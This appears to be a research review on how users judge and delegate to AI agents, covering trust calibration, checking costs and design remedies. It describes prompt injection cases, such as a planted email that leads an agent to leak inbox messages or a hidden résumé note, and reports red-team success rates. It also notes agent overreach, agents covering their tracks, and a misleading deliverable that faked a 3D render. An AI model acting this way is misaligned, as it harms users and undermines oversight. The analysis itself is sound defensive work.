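# What users believe about the trustworthiness of their AI agents, and whether design or training can correct it

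## AI agents, mental models and calibrated trust

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user by taking actions, such as sending email, buying goods, editing files or running code, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer. People now give agents access to their inboxes, payment cards and company files, and they must decide how much to hand over, how much of the work to check, and when to step in. Good decisions depend partly on the agent and partly on what the user believes about it. Psychologists and engineers have studied the same problem in autopilots, ship navigation and factory control for decades, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their work.

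### How an agent works and how it can fail

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that repeatedly plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished the task or needs the user. Besides the model, an agent has a harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), tools such as email or a calendar, and an environment (where it runs and the files and sites it can reach there).

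A user might ask an agent to book a trip to a conference. The agent searches the inbox for the invitation, finds the city and dates, and opens an airline's website. The morning flight has sold out, so it picks the afternoon one, pays with the stored card and adds the trip to the calendar. Instead of following a script, the agent chose each step based on the result of the last one. This makes it useful, but it also means the user cannot know beforehand exactly what it will do.

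Suppose the organisers send a second email moving the conference by a day, and the agent reads only the first. The flight, hotel and calendar entry all match, but they are all wrong. This is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the work looking finished and correct. The agent might also cancel a meeting that clashes with the flight, although the user asked only for a booking. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for. No attacker is involved in either case, and the agent is trying to do what the user wants but has misunderstood the user's wishes or the facts.

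Manipulation requires a third party. In a prompt injection, that party plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads and follows them against its user's wishes. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example similar to the travel case. An email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The attack works because the system doesn't clearly separate instructions it should trust from outside material it should only read. A person would find an email saying "forward the last ten messages" strange, but the model receives it as more text in the same stream as the user's own request, and a vulnerable model may act on it.

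The brief also discusses the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb among security practitioners that the risk of losing private data rises sharply when one agent can access such data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside. A travel-booking agent that reads mail and makes bookings has all three abilities by design, and restricting one, for instance by letting it read mail only from known senders, makes it less useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the possible damage grows directly with the trust and permissions that the user has granted.

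### Mental models, trust and reliance

A mental model is a user's working picture of what the agent can do, how it does it and how it can go wrong. It need not be technical or correct. A traveller who pictures a careful human assistant will assume the agent noticed the second email from the organisers, and so has no reason to look for a wrong date in a tidy confirmation. Another traveller may picture a search engine, which fetches text but never follows instructions in it, and so have no reason to worry that an email could misdirect the agent.

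Trust is the user's belief or attitude that the agent will do what the user wants. Reliance is what the user does, such as by handing over a task or accepting a result or an action without checking it. The distinction comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors* that AI researchers still use as a starting point. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, information and experience produce beliefs, beliefs produce trust, trust feeds an intention to rely on the agent, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A user short of time may rely on an agent without much trusting it, and a user who trusts it may still do the job by hand because setting up the agent takes more effort.

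Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, but the answers can be a poor guide to what those people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which participants filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, those who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures and the others caught 18.7%, the opposite of what their scores would suggest. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately, meaning that they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

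Lee and See divide the grounds for trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. An agent that has booked six trips without a problem has a good performance record. Process is how the automation operates and whether that suits the situation. A user who knows that the agent stops at the first email that seems to answer the question has process information, and will worry that a later email changed the dates, even after six good trips. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the user is using it for that purpose. In dealings between people, purpose corresponds to goodwill, and users can misjudge it when they anthropomorphize an agent, that is, attribute human qualities such as intentions, care or honesty to it. They may take a considerate tone as evidence that the agent looks after their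 interests.

People also infer one ground for trust from another. They take six good trips as a sign that the agent's method is sound, and a sound method as a sign that its designers have good intentions. These inferences are often reasonable, but prompt injection makes them unreliable. Six trips without an attack are almost no evidence of how the agent will behave under attack, and users would recognize that risk only if they knew something about the agent's process.

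Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust matches automation. Calibration means that the level of trust corresponds to what the automation can do, resolution means that trust rises and falls as much as capability does, and specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, a traveller may be right to trust an agent to find the cheapest fare but doubt its reading of a long email thread. A single overall rating of the agent, such as seven out of ten, hides this difference, which should determine which parts of the agent's work the traveller checks.

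Trusting automation too much or too little causes problems. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper gave the field its terms, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Lee and See describe cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. A user who redoes all of an AI agent's bookings by hand makes the same mistake as the mill operators.

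Most of this research concerns advice or supervised machines, where a person accepts or rejects the advice, or engages or disengages the machine. Users of agents have more to decide. Calibrated delegation means handing over, checking and stopping work according to how likely the agent is to fail and how serious a failure would be. Nominal awareness, by contrast, means knowing or saying that agents can fail or be manipulated, but not changing one's behaviour to match. Almost any user will agree that AI can make mistakes, but may still let an agent buy the wrong flight without checking the booking.

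### When a check is worth making

It would be wrong, though, to count every unchecked result as a lapse. Checking costs time, and a user who checked everything would have little reason to use an agent at all. A check is worth making when

chance of error × loss × chance that the check finds the error > cost of checking.

Suppose an agent's booking has a 5% chance of being wrong and a wrong booking costs $200 to fix, so the expected loss is $10. If a glance at the confirmation catches 40% of such errors, it saves $4 on average and is worth making if it takes $3 worth of the user's time. But if the confirmation repeats the mistaken date in every line, the error is harder to see. If the glance then catches only 20% of errors, it saves $2 and is no longer worth making, even though the agent's reliability and the size of the loss haven't changed. The glance has to catch at least 30% of errors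 to justify the time it takes.

A more thorough check may still be worthwhile. Reading the whole email thread with the organisers might take $6 worth of the user's time and find 90% of the errors, saving $9. This costs twice as much as the glance but leaves the user $3 better off, compared with $1 at most for the glance. Silent errors are often hard to spot in the finished product and much easier to find by checking the source.

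The rule also defines overreliance as accepting an agent's wrong work or action when a worthwhile check would have revealed the error. Accepting a wrong booking when no check was worth the effort is bad luck. To distinguish the two, researchers need to establish how much effort a check would have taken and what it would have found, as well as count how many wrong results people accepted.

The arithmetic holds only if the user finds the error in time to avoid the loss. A flight booking with free cancellation can be checked afterwards, but a payment to a stranger or the deletion of a folder has to be checked before the agent acts. Developers have two main ways to arrange this. An approval request is a prompt for the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. In automated review, a second AI system allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user.

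The same rule applies to manipulation, but the numbers are very different. The chance that an agent is manipulated is the chance that it encounters planted instructions multiplied by the chance that they work. If one task in a thousand exposed the agent to an attack, and one attack in five succeeded, the chance per task would be 0.02%. A $3 check that caught 40% of such cases would then be worth its price only if the loss exceeded $37,500. Nobody knows the frequency of attacks on ordinary users well enough to use it in the formula with confidence. But when losses are rare and large, checking each task by hand is hard to justify, and it makes more sense to reduce what the agent could lose.

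### Discrimination and suspicion

A user who starts to question the agent's work more often may have learned to recognise its errors, or may only have grown more suspicious of everything. Counting the errors the user catches does not distinguish between the two.

In a hypothetical set of 100 results, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. At first, the user questions 2 of the wrong results and 5 of the right ones. Some months later, or after a training course, the user reviews a similar set and questions 6 of the wrong results and 30 of the right ones.

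| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results questioned, of 10 | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) |
| Right results questioned, of 90 | 5 (5.6%) | 30 (33.3%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Judged by errors caught, the user has improved threefold. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise, gives a different verdict. Its measure of sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), compares the share of wrong results that the user questions with the share of right ones. Each share goes through a function, z, which turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve in standard deviations, and d′ is the difference:

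d′ = z(share of wrong results questioned) − z(share of right results questioned).

At the start this is −0.84 − (−1.59), or about 0.75. Later it is 0.25 − (−0.43), or about 0.68. A d′ of zero would mean that the user questions right and wrong results equally often. The user was somewhat better than that at the start and is no better now. What has moved is the threshold for raising a question. Had the user come to question 6 wrong results while still questioning only 5 right ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.85, and that would have been learning. (With so few wrong results the figure is unstable. One more catch in the later round would have lifted it to about 0.96, so a serious experiment needs many more errors than ten.)

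More suspicion can be worthwhile. The user asked 29 more questions and caught 4 more errors. At $3 per question, the extra questions cost $87. Catching the extra errors saves $800 if each is worth $200, but only $80 if each is worth $20, which leaves the user worse off than before. A general warning to be careful can make users more suspicious, which helps or harms them depending on the stakes. Better discrimination helps in both cases because it finds more errors with the same number of questions.

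Suspicion also tends to fade. In the later round, 30 of the user's 36 questions were groundless. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rarely the event it detects occurs. A user whose doubts prove groundless five times out of six is in much the same position as an operator with a bad alarm, and may stop questioning the agent or stop using it.

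### How often agents fail now

To judge whether users' beliefs are right, we need to know how often agents fail. AI agents have no single failure rate, but two sets of tests, one of mistakes and one of manipulation, give an idea of the range.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of the quality of agents' finished work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Three human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard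 on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were easy to see. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of deliverables and corrupt or otherwise unusable files in 17.6%.

By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a score of 41.3% for it in the benchmark table of *Claude Fable 5.2*. Other strong models in that table scored about half as much, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

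These commissions are hard, so the results don't imply that an agent gets most flight bookings wrong. The projects also leave out some of what makes office work difficult. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, which everyday requests often are not. On this set of projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as the time a person would need rose. Agents could not transcribe music, which is quick work for a skilled professional, but they finished some pieces of digital art or coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. These results undercut the assumption, which users might naturally make, that a job that would take a person ten minutes is safe to hand over and a job of ten hours is not.

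The failures are also becoming harder to see. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. To find the fault, the client would have had to open the 3D file in the right program, which takes more work and which many clients could not do.

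The most useful recent figures on manipulation come from tests that the firm Trajectory Labs ran in July 2026 on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the tests and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), along with other evidence in favour of automated review. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which the agent encountered planted instructions while working, and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could have harmed the user, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud.

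| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automated review | none |
| Latest Claude models, without review (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automated review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The comparison between companies needs some care because the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and used their own browser connection instead of the ones the companies supply, which have safeguards. OpenAI had also released a new version of its review system by the time the results appeared. The difference within Codex is easier to interpret because the model and the attacks were the same. The choice of mode, which users can set themselves, more than tripled the rate.

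A model's vulnerability to prompt injection also depends on the kind of work it is doing. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. It is therefore impossible to say whether a model is safe against prompt injection without specifying the task, the settings and the number of attempts an attacker can make.

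A user's correct belief about agents can go out of date within months. Someone who concluded in October 2025 that agents fail at nearly every freelance project was right, but by November 2026 the best agent was completing about two in five. The checks worth making also change. If a new version of the travel agent halves its errors, from 5% of bookings to 2.5%, the $3 glance at the confirmation that used to save $4 on average now saves $2, so a user who keeps checking is wasting time. If the same user then lets the agent book trips that would cost $1,000 to put right, the glance saves $10 and is worth making again.

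## Four views on how users could come to delegate well

Few users will work out what a $3 glance is worth before each booking, so if they are to delegate well, something simpler has to bring their habits into line with what agents can do. Developers and researchers have proposed four candidates: ordinary experience, better interfaces, training with simulated attacks, and protection that works even when the user isn't paying attention. People often hold more than one of these views, but each makes its own assumptions about why users go wrong.

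### Experience teaches

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Experienced users were more likely than newcomers to switch these requests off, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the two habits together as a shift from approving actions in advance to intervening when something needs correcting.

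Approving every step suits someone who doesn't yet know where the agent fails. But it uses up attention on routine actions and becomes impractical when a task involves hundreds of them. After some months, a user may know that the agent writes tests reliably but often gets database changes wrong, and can then review only the database changes. This is the specificity that Lee and See describe, and no manual could provide it for one person's own files and ways of working. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. It advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, because that would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It asks developers to give users a trustworthy view of the agent's activity and a simple way to redirect it.

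Experience could also correct underuse. Anthropic argues that models can already handle more independence than people give them, and a user who has never let the agent finish a job alone cannot find that out. Developers can also train an agent to stop and ask when a request is unclear, so the user doesn't have to spot every problem unaided.

This argument assumes that users notice failures soon enough to learn from them. Software meets that condition unusually well, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking work may take as much expertise as doing it. A traveller who arrives at the conference a day early will notice the agent's mistake, but one who paid $60 too much for the flight may never know. The argument also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and that users who have stopped approving individual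 steps still watch what the agent does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, gives a reason to doubt that last assumption. Someone who clicks "allow" for the hundredth time may be tired or close to a deadline, and the click is then weak evidence of trust. If so, part of what looks like learning is a reaction to badly designed requests.

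### Interfaces can calibrate

People who would start with the interface think users delegate poorly because agents show them the wrong things at the wrong moment, not because users are careless. For example, an agent might show a long log when the user has no time to read it, or a tidy confirmation with a wrong date in it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, trace the problem to the act of delegating. People who receive an unexpected email ask whether it is safe, but people who have given an agent a job focus on whether it is done and have little attention left for anything else. A general notice at the start of the session cannot overcome that concentration. Li and colleagues therefore want designers to give up the ideal of effortless use and introduce "calibrated friction", meaning interruptions that break the user's concentration at points where checking takes little effort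 and that show where the agent's information came from.

The booking example shows why making the check easy matters as much as interrupting the user. If the payment screen showed the proposed dates beside the organisers' latest message about them, the $3 glance might catch 90% of errors instead of 40%. Its net benefit would then rise from $1 to $6, with no change in the agent's reliability or the user's vigilance. But the screen would have to take the message directly from the inbox. If the agent picks the message, it will pick the only one it read, and the wrong date will look well supported.

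Salerno and colleagues apply similar reasoning to permissions. The practitioners they interviewed said they wanted records of what an agent had done, yet often gave up reading the records they already had. More information would help these users only if the tool highlighted the few items that matter, such as consequential actions, unexpected behaviour and the files or services the agent touched. A request to delete something should state whether and how the user can undo the deletion. Tools should also distinguish what the user permitted from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too, without breaking any rule. Refusals are just as ambiguous. A user who denies access to a password file may object only to the agent opening that file, or to any approach that needs the password, and this determines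 which other routes the agent may try.

Designers can also move the decision earlier. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, which Anthropic introduced because people tune out repeated requests, the agent presents its whole plan before it starts, and the user can edit or reject it. A traveller might not notice one calendar change among thirty actions, but could well object to a plan that includes "cancel Thursday's meeting".

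Passi and Singh (2026) observed a laboratory team testing coding agents, and in *The Oversight Fallacy* they explain why a stop button alone achieves little. To intervene in time, a user needs to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without those conditions, the user cannot tell when to press the button.

A system can warn users at the right moment even if it can't recognise, and so avoid, its own mistakes. It only has to recognise payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, which it can do by type, and leave the judgement to the user. Whether users will exercise that judgement is less certain. Li and colleagues themselves caution that people may take a warning as a sign of a well-made product and trust it more.

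### Training can calibrate

Even a good display doesn't help a user who cannot interpret it. A traveller may see an unfamiliar address in the list of sent mail and think nothing of it, because they have no idea what an attack on an agent looks like.

Li and colleagues, who also argue for better interfaces, doubt that telling users to be careful is enough. Conventional security training teaches people to distrust messages from strangers, but with an agent, the deception comes through an assistant the user chose. In one of their examples, a hiring manager asks an agent to compare applicants, and a hidden note in one résumé biases its recommendation. The manager never sees the note, only plausible advice from a familiar tool.

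Li and colleagues propose training users in a "security flight simulator", and offer their own research platform as a prototype. The trainee does an ordinary job, such as choosing a candidate or working through an inbox, in a realistic but isolated setting where failures do no damage. The simulator corrupts what the agent reads, what it remembers or the tools it uses. The trainee accepts or questions the result, then learns about the attack behind it. Li and colleagues expect this to turn a vague worry about privacy into a more specific and useful understanding, such as knowing that data can leak when an agent passes it from one tool to another.

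Ordinary use is a poor substitute because it gives users few chances to learn. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators for much the same reason. At the illustrative rate in the previous section, one agent task in 5,000 would end in a successful attack. A person who gave an agent ten tasks a day would wait about 500 days for one, on average, and might not notice it, since a hijacked email agent can delete the evidence.

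For this to work, people must recognise real attacks that look different from the rehearsed ones, even after months without an attack. They must also get better at telling good work from bad, not just more suspicious. Li and colleagues think the effort is unavoidable because agents work in open environments where no technical safeguard is fully reliable, so the user often ends up as the last line of defence, whether or not anyone planned it.

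### Protection should not rest on vigilance

The same weakness in users supports the opposite conclusion. If busy people overlook attacks, a system that relies on them to notice attacks is badly designed, and protection should come from something other than their attention.

Anthropic makes this case for auto mode, its version of automated review. It argues that approval requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Approving becomes a habit, and some users switch the checks off entirely to avoid the interruptions. An automated reviewer therefore only has to do better than these users, not match an ideal user who reads every line.

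The design, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the reviewer some advantages over a person. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. The reviewer also doesn't need to work out why the agent went wrong, because blocking the action prevents the harm whether the agent was overeager, mistaken about the facts, manipulated or pursuing a goal of its own. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, and after repeated blocks the decision returns to the user.

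The second part of the case is restricted access, which is needed because reviewers also miss things. The Frontier Model Forum argues that security shouldn't depend on detection alone while defences against prompt injection are still immature, and it recommends fixed limits that no text the agent reads can override. If an email agent can write only to approved recipients, a planted instruction to forward private messages to an attacker fails even if nobody notices it. OpenAI also argued for limiting the damage a successful attack can do, in a March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection. It reasoned that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, and that filters for suspicious text can't reliably catch such stories.

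Passi and Singh add an argument about fairness. They warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause. They would keep users involved but divide the work. Builders would make agents easier to inspect and steer, and organisations would assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, dispute how far automation can go. A reviewer judges actions against the user's request, but requests are imprecise. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a more capable model cannot supply it. The reviewer is also a language model that an attacker may be able to manipulate. A rule that the user states outright, such as "read only files in this folder", needs no guesswork, and ordinary software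 can enforce it exactly. They also note that none of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they examined in April 2026 left safety to a model alone.

That last argument weakened four months later, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans, although users can still set limits and take back decisions. Hiding outside text from the reviewer also partly answers the worry about manipulation. The argument about missing information is much stronger. When a user says "cancel my job" and several jobs have similar names, the reviewer can only block the action and ask, however intelligent it is. Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

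The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because stating your intentions to an agent is different from monitoring it. Wang and colleagues criticize today's approval requests, which they say lead people to press OK without thinking. They propose that software approve low-risk actions, draft rules for the user to edit, and raise ambiguities before the work begins. A user who has set a good rule would then not need to watch the agent work.

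### Where the views fit together

A developer can act on all four views at once. Suppose the travel agent can pay only airlines and hotels, and can email only people the user has approved. An automated reviewer stops it from cancelling a meeting that the user never mentioned. Before it pays, the screen shows the dates beside the organisers' latest message, along with the cancellation terms. The user once watched a planted email take over a practice inbox, and knows from a year of trips that the agent finds good fares but overlooks corrections.

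Each of these measures can catch problems that the others miss. Restricted access won't stop an agent from booking a flight for the wrong date, because the payment and the airline are both permitted. The automated reviewer may also approve the booking, since the user did ask for a flight. The user has the best chance of catching the mistake, because they can check the date in the organisers' message. But if a hidden instruction tells the agent to forward private mail, a fixed limit on recipients protects the user better than any amount of attention.

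The measures can also interfere with one another. Automated review prevents some of the small failures users might have learned from, and Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee because people relax. Deliberate interruptions make it harder to leave an agent running for hours, which is much of the appeal of auto mode. An employer with only one hour per employee has to choose between a session in the simulator and narrowing the agent's permissions.

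### The questions on which they part

How much weight each measure deserves depends on how users behave in practice.

- Do users notice when an agent fails? If they don't, experience has little to teach them. Mistakes and manipulation need separate answers, since a wrong date stands in the confirmation for anyone to see, while a hijacked agent may cover its tracks.
- Does experience correct users' beliefs? People who give an agent more freedom may have learned where it is reliable or may have tired of clicking. If they have learned, their checks should concentrate on the work where it fails.
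- Does human-like behaviour mislead them? If a considerate manner raises trust without any gain in reliability, months of pleasant use could teach the wrong lesson, and changing the agent's manner might do more good than another display.
- Do displays of plans and steps lead users to reject bad work, or do they mainly reassure?
- Does training help people catch attacks they haven't rehearsed, weeks later, without making them question sound work more often?
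- Do approval requests lead users to refuse harmful actions, and does automated review stop more of them? A fair test would compare the reviewer with people in the middle of real work, and would include actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them.

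## What users believe about their agents and what they hand over

All four views make assumptions about how users initially understand what an agent does and decide what to give it. Researchers have begun to describe both. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, which record what people say, and a smaller part comes from watching people work with an agent.

### How newcomers picture an agent

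Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time. Most of the participants knew AI well, and 20 used chatbots or similar tools almost every day. The study reviewed how companies marketed 102 agents and chose three tasks that reflected the marketing: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional growth. Participants worked on two tasks for 20 minutes each while thinking aloud. They used Operator, an OpenAI agent that the company has since built into ChatGPT, or Manus, a general-purpose agent that shows a live view of the computer it is operating.

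The researchers had picked tasks that the agents could do, and participants mostly finished them and liked the agents. But the agents' abilities often did not match what participants expected. Some expected too little, like the participant who thought he would have to supply the material for his slides and found that the agent had researched the topic itself. Others expected the wrong thing. Operator could not make slides on its own, so it asked users to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking her to make the slides herself, and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me".

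People hesitated to send a prompt without a clear idea of what the agent would do in response, a problem that Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some participants gave the agent only the first step because they believed it needed to be given one step at a time, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote a long, detailed first prompt because they thought everything depended on it.

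They also made up explanations for what they saw. One wondered whether switching off the agent's running log would make it work faster. When Operator froze without an error message, users blamed the website, the security settings on their own computer, or themselves. Many then reworded their prompts, although the wording was not the problem. Users who think their wording was at fault will write more careful prompts, but won't learn that the agent gets stuck on certain websites.

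Some people's mental models improved during the session. One participant first imagined the agent as a rigid tool but came to treat it "as if it were an administrative assistant", which was closer to what it could do. This comparison is less reliable for predicting how an agent fails, because it can lead users to assume that the agent has noticed everything relevant, as a careful person would.

### What experienced users know

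These participants were new to agents, and the products date from 2025. Salerno and colleagues studied people with far more practice. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners, 14 of whom used AI assistants daily, and then surveyed 115 others about the same topics.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, and only 0.9% said they did not understand it at all. In the interviews, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The method probably explains part of the difference, since ticking "full understanding" is easier than explaining to an interviewer how an agent chooses its next step.

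For the practitioners interviewed, understanding an agent meant being able to follow what they could see, such as changed files, logs and finished code. They were much less sure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission, or where their data went. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another could not tell what instructions an agent was passing to the smaller agents it had started. Even those who had studied machine learning theory were still unsure about these questions.

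The survey contains the same tension. Of the 115 respondents, 84 (73.0%) claimed full understanding, but 72 (62.6%) doubted that agents were really doing what they said they were doing, so at least 41 people did both. Their claim makes sense if "understanding" means being able to judge the result. In Lee and See's terms, they had information about the agent's performance but little about its process.

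To make up for this, 73.9% of practitioners read the agent's changes themselves, 67.0% look at its logs or reasoning, and 39.1% have another tool or agent check the work. Such review suits programming, where most of the work leaves a record that an expert can read. It is less useful for finding out whether the agent opened a private file or sent data elsewhere, since the finished code looks the same either way.

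Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, so their respondents may hold stronger views about permissions than most. These respondents are also among the people best placed to understand an agent. Someone who uses an agent to sort email lacks their training and has no list of changes to read.

### Can an agent be hijacked by what it reads?

No published survey appears to have asked the public whether a web page or an email can take control of an agent that reads it, so it is unclear how many users have even heard of prompt injection. A few surveys about chatbots ask similar questions.

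People know that hidden text can steer an AI system. In the survey reported in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), only 11.9% of respondents were fully unaware of system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot and that users normally don't see. Many respondents worried that companies would use these prompts to promote an agenda or favour their own products. But prompt injection gives the same kind of influence to any stranger who can get a page or a message in front of the agent, and people who are wary of the company may not suspect this.

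*Beyond PII* (2025), a study of what chatbots can infer about their users, cites earlier research in which users assumed that ChatGPT and similar systems work like search engines. Search engines don't follow instructions in what they find, so users who assume this have no reason to expect that an agent might.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of regular chatbot users and concludes that the conditions researchers describe for prompt injection occur in everyday use. Some respondents also shared highly sensitive data such as passwords, but their habits alone don't show whether they knew the risk.

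The missing knowledge affects which permissions look safe. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access. This preference is sound protection against mistakes, because an agent that can only read cannot delete anything. But planted instructions reach an agent through what it reads, and permission to read an inbox gives it two parts of the lethal trifecta, private data and untrusted content.

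Practitioners did protect themselves against leaks by withholding data. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information. People who follow that rule have little to lose if an agent is hijacked, but the rule doesn't help them decide whether to let an agent read a stranger's web page.

### Handing over work task by task

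What people trust an agent with depends largely on how much a failure would harm them, and in particular on whether they could undo it and whether other people would see it.

The clearest example is an experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), in which 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech did five tasks with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can edit files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with comparable powers. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

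| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the email far more than anything else the agent did, and trusted the agent least with it. Pochampally and colleagues had rated the submission check as having the highest stakes, since a student who handed in the wrong file could lose marks, but students scored it much like the search for a deadline. The agent only named the file, and the student could open it before submitting, whereas the email went straight to the professor. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not make people withdraw trust,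 and suggest that trust depends on whether an action is both irreversible and visible to others.

On this reading, the students were sensible. They could check the agent's advice before acting on it, so an approval request would have added little, but their last chance to check the email was just before it was sent.

Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking them to confirm, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission.

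The term covers two situations that call for different remedies. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for, which was a harmless case of overreach. In the email task, the agent was supposed to write and send a message. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it. The student had given that instruction before there was any text to judge, so it didn't amount to approving the wording. A setting that permits the agent to send email would let it follow the instruction but wouldn't address the objection, whereas a preview before sending would do both.

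The experiment has some weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. Every student did the tasks in the same order. The version of OpenClaw they used sent emails without showing them first, so the ratings partly reflect that design. Students also thought the agent did worst on the email, and they may have trusted it less for that reason rather than because a sent email can't be undone. The schedule partly tests this explanation. It had the second-lowest success rating, but students had little desire to approve it beforehand. A somewhat weaker result was therefore not enough to make them want approval, although the drop in success was smaller than for the email.

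Wanting the agent to ask is also different from wanting to check its work more. The students' wish to verify results by hand did not differ significantly between tasks, and neither did the amount of supervision they thought the agent needed.

Practitioners make similar distinctions in their own work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% would never let an agent act with full administrator rights. In an isolated environment, where mistakes can't spread, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission. One interviewee, who preferred to delete files personally, relied on backups and version history to recover from errors.

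The effect of an audience also appears in ordinary chatbot use. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of US adults by a company that sells market research, found that 39% would not consider using AI to draft or proofread written content, while 52% would not consider using it to write an email to someone. The difference may be that an email has a recipient, but an email may also feel more personal.

### Delegation across everyday life

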